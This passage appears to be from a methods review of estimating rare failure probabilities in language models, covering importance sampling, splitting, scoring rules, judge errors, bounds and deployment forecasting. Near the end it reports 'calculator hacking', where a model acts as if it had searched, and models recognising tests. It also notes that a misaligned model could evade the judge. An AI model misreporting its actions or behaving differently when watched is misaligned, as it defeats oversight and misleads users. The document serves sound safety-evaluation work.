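The effective sample size can't reveal a missing route to failure. For failures with weights w, it equals (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of failures if the weights are equal. Suppose 80% of a model's failure probability comes from plain instructions and 20% from stories that contain the same instructions. A proposal that samples only the stories might produce 400 failures in 1,000 answers, all with weights near 5 × 10^-6. The effective sample size is then about 400, but the estimate of 2 × 10^-6 is only a fifth of the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes that the effective sample size can stay high when the sample has missed important kinds of failure.

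Sampling more answers from the same proposal rarely helps. A second proposal, trained with different examples or a different surrogate, may produce the plain instructions. If both proposals generate the same number of answers, the evaluator can pool them and weight each answer by its original probability divided by its average probability under the two proposals. Each answer's weight is then at most twice what it would be under the proposal more likely to produce it.

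A single failure from another source, such as a human red team, can also test the estimate. The evaluator computes the weight this answer would have had in the run. If the weight is 40, one such answer among 1,000 would have added 0.04 to an estimate of 2 × 10^-6, so the proposal probably misses most failures of that kind.

In splitting, the evaluator can trace every failed answer back to its ancestor at the first checkpoint. Suppose 1,000 failures descend from three ancestors, which account for 90%, 5% and 5% of the total weight. Applying the formula for effective sample size to the ancestors instead of the answers gives 1 / (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or about 1.2. The evaluator then has a lot of data on what follows one opening but very little on how often the model writes such openings. Independent runs help because they don't share ancestors.

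If a researcher tunes the settings on the test prompts and fixes them before the final run, the estimates are still right on average, but the reported accuracy may not carry over to new prompts. Angell and colleagues included the 31 or so requests they had used for tuning in their test, so separate results for the other 282 would be a cleaner test. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu developed their method on four of eight prompt distributions and finalised it before they ran it on the other four.

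### Rehearsing on events with a known probability

An evaluator can rehearse the whole procedure on an event whose probability is known independently, such as the appearance of a rare token. To score the results, *Iterative Unalignment* uses the quantile log error. The log error of one estimate is

|log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|,

so an estimate ten times too high or ten times too low has an error of 1. An estimate of zero has an infinite error. The quantile log error is the 95th percentile over repeated runs, and a value of 1 means that at least 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth.

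The table compares three invented methods, each run 20 times on an event with probability 10^-6. Method B is the one described above. The mean squared error is relative to the true probability.

| Method | Estimates (× 10^-6) | Mean (× 10^-6) | Mean squared error | Quantile log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 ten times, 1.5 ten times | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.1 nineteen times, 18.1 once | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.0 |
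| C | 1.11 eighteen times, 0 twice | 1.0 | 0.11 | infinite |

The mean can't distinguish the methods. C has the lowest mean squared error, because an estimate of zero adds at most 1 to the sum, however misleading it is. The mean squared error also depends heavily on luck. Without its one high run, B's would fall from 15.4 to 0.81. A has the lowest quantile log error, and this measure rules out C because a tenth of its runs gave an estimate of zero.

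Twenty runs are too few to measure a 95th percentile well. A method that misses by more than a factor of ten in 10% of runs has a 39% chance of missing that badly at most once in 20 runs, which would make it seem to meet the standard. *Iterative Unalignment* used 64,000 answers for each event and method, enough for 500 estimates from 128 answers each.

A method that works on rare tokens may not work on harmful answers, which take many more forms. The evaluator should also test it on harmful requests with failure rates high enough to check by direct sampling, such as 10^-2, 10^-3 and 10^-4. If the error grows as the failure rate falls, it will probably be larger still at 10^-6.

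### What proper evaluation means

Parulekar and Liu call a scoring rule proper if people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Squared log error isn't proper. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a failure probability is equally likely to be 10^-4 or 10^-6. The chance that the next answer fails is then the average, 5.05 × 10^-5, but reporting 10^-5, about five times lower, minimizes the expected squared log error.

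They want a rule that is proper, treats the same relative error alike at every level of rarity, stays finite for an estimate of zero, and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss for an estimate e of a true probability p is

loss = ∫ from p to e of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The exponent α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 0, the loss is half the squared error. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is 4.8 times as large as for the high one, and the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. These comparisons ignore the small constant ε. Its effect is the same as adding ε to both the estimate and the true value, which keeps the penalty finite at zero.

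When α is below 2, this formula alone would give more weight to errors on common events than to equal relative errors on rare ones. To prevent this, Parulekar and Liu multiply each event's loss by p^(α−2). They point out that the correct probability still gets the best score, which is true when the true probability is fixed, but the multiplier changes the best report for an evaluator who is unsure of that probability. With α = 1.5, the best report in the example above is again 10^-5.

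The choice of α can also change which method scores better, as it did in their comparison of splitting with Quadratic Logit Decomposition. An evaluator should therefore choose α before seeing the results, based on how much harm a missed danger and a false alarm would each do.

### The chemists' committor test

Chemists have a separate test for the guide, meaning the progress score or learned committor. They collect configurations that the guide places at the transition state, start many trajectories from each, and plot a histogram of the fraction that reaches B from each configuration. A good guide gives one narrow peak at 0.5, while a bad one gives values that spread out or pile up near 0 and 1. Ma and Li stress that the average isn't enough, because values spread evenly from 0 to 1 also average 0.5.

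*The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* (2026) applies the test to salt crystals forming in water. For each of three concentrations, the researchers took 100 configurations with estimated committors between 0.45 and 0.55 and ran 20 trajectories from each. All three histograms peaked near 0.5.

Small errors in the guide can make the test fail. *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting* (2024) tests a guide on a simple two-dimensional landscape, with 1,000 configurations and 100 trajectories from each. When the guide was position along one axis, the histogram had a single peak at 0.5. Rotating that axis by three degrees produced two peaks, near 0 and 1. *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps* (2021) uses the test to compare two computed committors that disagreed. With 200 trajectories from each of 1,000 points,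 the test showed that one was a good approximation and the other was qualitatively wrong.

Some of the spread in any histogram is sampling noise. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (2020) describes the histogram as the true distribution blurred by binomial noise, which the researcher can remove from the measured spread. If the histogram has mean μ and standard deviation s, and each value comes from N trajectories, the variance of the true committors is

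[s² − μ(1 − μ)/N] / (1 − 1/N).

With 20 trajectories per configuration and a mean of 0.5, sampling noise gives the estimates a standard deviation of 0.11 even if the guide is perfect. A measured standard deviation of 0.20 implies that the true values have a standard deviation of about 0.17.

For text, the evaluator can collect prefixes with the same predicted committor, generate rollouts from each with the unmodified model, and plot the distribution of failure rates. Testing only at a committor of one half would miss the very small values that matter early in a search. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020) notes that a good guide gives a single sharp peak at any value, so the same test works at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

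Suppose the evaluator takes 50 prefixes with a predicted committor of 0.01 and generates 100 rollouts from each. If the prediction is right for all of them, about 18 prefixes will have no failures, and most of the others will have one or two. If instead 45 have a committor of zero and five have a committor of 0.1, the average is still 0.01, but the 45 will have no failures and the five will have about ten each. In that case, the guide's predictions are calibrated on average but don't separate the prefixes that can lead to failure from those that can't.

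This test takes 5,000 rollouts when the failure probability is 0.01, and 50,000 when it is 0.001 if each prefix gets enough rollouts to expect one failure. At probabilities much below 0.001, the test takes too many rollouts to be practical. If the guide will choose between answers to one prompt, all the prefixes should come from the same prompt. If the guide fails the test, a splitting estimate that uses it is still unbiased but noisier.

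### When the judge makes most of the hits

None of these checks detects a judge that marks harmless answers as harmful. Suppose the true failure rate is 10^-5 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among a million ordinary answers, about 10 are real failures and 1,000 are false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged answers are real failures and the measured failure rate is about 100 times too high.

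Guided search makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce this error. If the judge's verdict defines the target, the ideal proposal reproduces the mix of answers the judge flags, so 99% of its samples will be answers flagged by mistake. All the runs will give a failure probability of about 0.001. A committor learned from the same verdicts will also pass the histogram test, because it correctly predicts the judge's verdicts.

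Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the estimate is not practical. To estimate the true rate of 10^-5 to within 10%, the evaluator would have to know the false-alarm rate to within 10^-6, or 0.1% of its value. Measuring it that precisely would take about a million false alarms, and so about a billion answers known to be harmless.

Checking the hits again takes less work. The evaluator draws hits in proportion to their weights, has people or a stronger judge read them, and multiplies the original estimate by the share they confirm. If 1% are real, reducing the error to 10% takes about 9,900 checks. A second automatic judge can reduce that number by filtering the hits first. If it repeats a tenth of the first judge's false alarms and misses no real failures, about 9% of the remaining hits are real, and about 1,000 checks are enough. The second judge should differ from the first as much as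 possible, since two versions of the same model may make the same mistakes.

Checking hits can't recover failures the judge missed. At a rate of 10^-5, a random sample of the unflagged answers is unlikely to contain any. The evaluator can test the judge on harmful answers from other sources, but these may not resemble the missed ones. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge doesn't detect.

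### Guaranteed bounds

For direct sampling, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives limits that hold with a chosen confidence at any sample size. If x of n independent answers fail, the 95% limits are the solutions of two equations:

- The lower limit is the failure probability at which x or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time.
- The upper limit is the failure probability at which x or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time.

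Ten failures in 10,000 answers give an interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018. If there are no failures in n answers, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 0.00037 for 10,000 answers. The 3/n rule gives a slightly lower upper limit because it puts all 5% of the allowed error on that side.

The interval assumes independent, unweighted answers, so it doesn't apply to the output of splitting or importance sampling. It is also invalid if the evaluator stops sampling as soon as a failure appears. In a test of 313 prompts, each with its own 95% interval, up to about 16 intervals can be expected to miss the true value.

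Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound that needs no confidence level. The program explores the tree of possible answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful branches it finds:

1. Choose the unexpanded prefix with the highest score, which combines its probability with how closely its activations resemble those of harmful answers.
2. Compute the model's next-token probabilities and extend the prefix by each of the 10 or 20 most likely tokens.
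3. Have the judge check each new prefix. If it is harmful, add its probability to the total and leave that branch. Otherwise, keep it for later expansion.
4. After half of the budget, follow the most promising prefixes to longer answers by always adding the most likely token.

As with any pruned token tree, missed branches could only add to the total, so a poor score wastes search effort, but the total is still a valid lower bound. The researchers found the harmful direction in the activations by comparing 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from an unrestricted model.

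Each of the four experiments used one prompt that asked for dangerous or illegal information. The budget was 1,000 generated tokens. The table gives the results at temperature 1.0, with sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens.

| Experiment | Model | Tree-search lower bound | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10^-14 | 0 to 0.26 |
| II | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3 × 10^-7 | 0 to 0.05 |
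| III | Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9 × 10^-10 | 0 to 0.09 |
| IV | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.8 × 10^-8 | 0 to 0.10 |

Direct sampling found no failures at this budget, but it had almost no chance of finding any. The upper limits imply that it drew only about 12 answers in Experiment I and about 70 in Experiment II. The tree search also found a token that led to harmful answers and had a low probability, although it was consistently among the ten most likely. Splitting handles this kind of decisive token badly.

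The lower bounds prove that failures are possible but not that they are rare. In Experiment II, the true probability could be anywhere from 4.3 × 10^-7 to about 0.05, a more than 100,000-fold range. In Experiment III, changing the limit from 10 to 20 tokens raised the bound more than fiftyfold, to 4.3 × 10^-8, so the bounds at this budget can be far below the true probability.

Whether a bound is certain also depends on the judge and the sampling settings. In the first three experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, even in a general explanation or after a warning. The bounds apply to a model restricted to its 10 or 20 most likely tokens. If the software rescales those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, the bounds may be too high for unrestricted sampling. Step 3 would also take much more computation with a language model as the judge, since 500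 expansions with ten tokens each require 5,000 verdicts.

### From one prompt to a deployment

A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was 9.3 × 10^-7 with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful rewording. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced failures sooner.

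They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request usually appeared in both groups. This made the task easier than predicting the results for new requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They call each prompt's failure probability, q, its elicitation probability. For the ten prompts with the highest q, they plot −ln(−ln q) against the logarithm of the share of prompts whose q is at least that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts a nearly straight line for many distributions, and they extend this line to larger numbers of prompts.

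For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically has q = 10^-6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has q = 10^-4. Then −ln q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. A straight line means that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 should have q ≈ 0.002, and the most dangerous in 100,000 q ≈ 0.017.

The same line gives an estimate of the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer:

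1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

This can be large even if every q is small. With 100,000 prompts at q = 10^-6, it is 9.5%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

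Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They suggest importance sampling to measure q with less compute. But the line depends on only ten prompts, and the method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution, which is false if an attacker learns from the model's refusals.

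In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) start from real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, from people who allow their data to be used for improving models. They cut each conversation after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grading model checks real traffic, so OpenAI can compare the forecast from the simulated replies with what happened. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red teaming.

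Across three releases, forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

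The largest error was 21-fold. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An evaluator who restarts agents from saved prefixes has the same problem, which a better sampling method can't fix.

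Real conversations also reduce the risk that the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. If recognising a test changes how often a model fails, even a perfect estimate from benchmark prompts will not apply outside the benchmark.

The simulation uses direct sampling, so it will probably miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling over prompts.

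Guided search could estimate the failure probability of each sampled conversation, but it can't replace a large sample of conversations. In the previous section's example, a disguised request that accounted for one prompt in a million caused 83% of the failures. A sample of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly miss that request, however accurate each estimate was.

### What a report should state

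A reader needs enough detail to repeat the estimate and to see which choices could change it:

- **The event:** the model version, temperature, token limit and any restriction on unlikely tokens, as well as the prompt or the distribution of prompts. For conversations, this includes how the simulated user behaves and how many turns it gets.
- **The judge:** its instructions and threshold, its treatment of unfinished answers, how many hits people checked, and the share they confirmed.
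- **The result of every run**, including zeros, with the average and the spread.
- **The full cost:** answers, tokens and verdicts, including those used for training and pilot runs.
- **The tuning:** which prompts the researcher used to choose the score, proposal, checkpoints and other settings, and when those settings were fixed.
- **The diagnostics:** the effective sample size, the share of the largest weight, the number of distinct ancestors, and the result from a second proposal or score.
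- **The rehearsal:** the quantile log error on events of similar rarity with known probabilities.
- **Any bounds**, with their confidence level and the sampling settings they cover.
- **The step to deployment:** where the prompts came from, when people wrote them, and what the forecast assumes about future users.

If two proposals give estimates of 10^-8 and 10^-6, the report should include both and list the kinds of failure each proposal found. The higher estimate deserves more weight if people have confirmed the failures behind it, because missing a route to failure can only lower an estimate.
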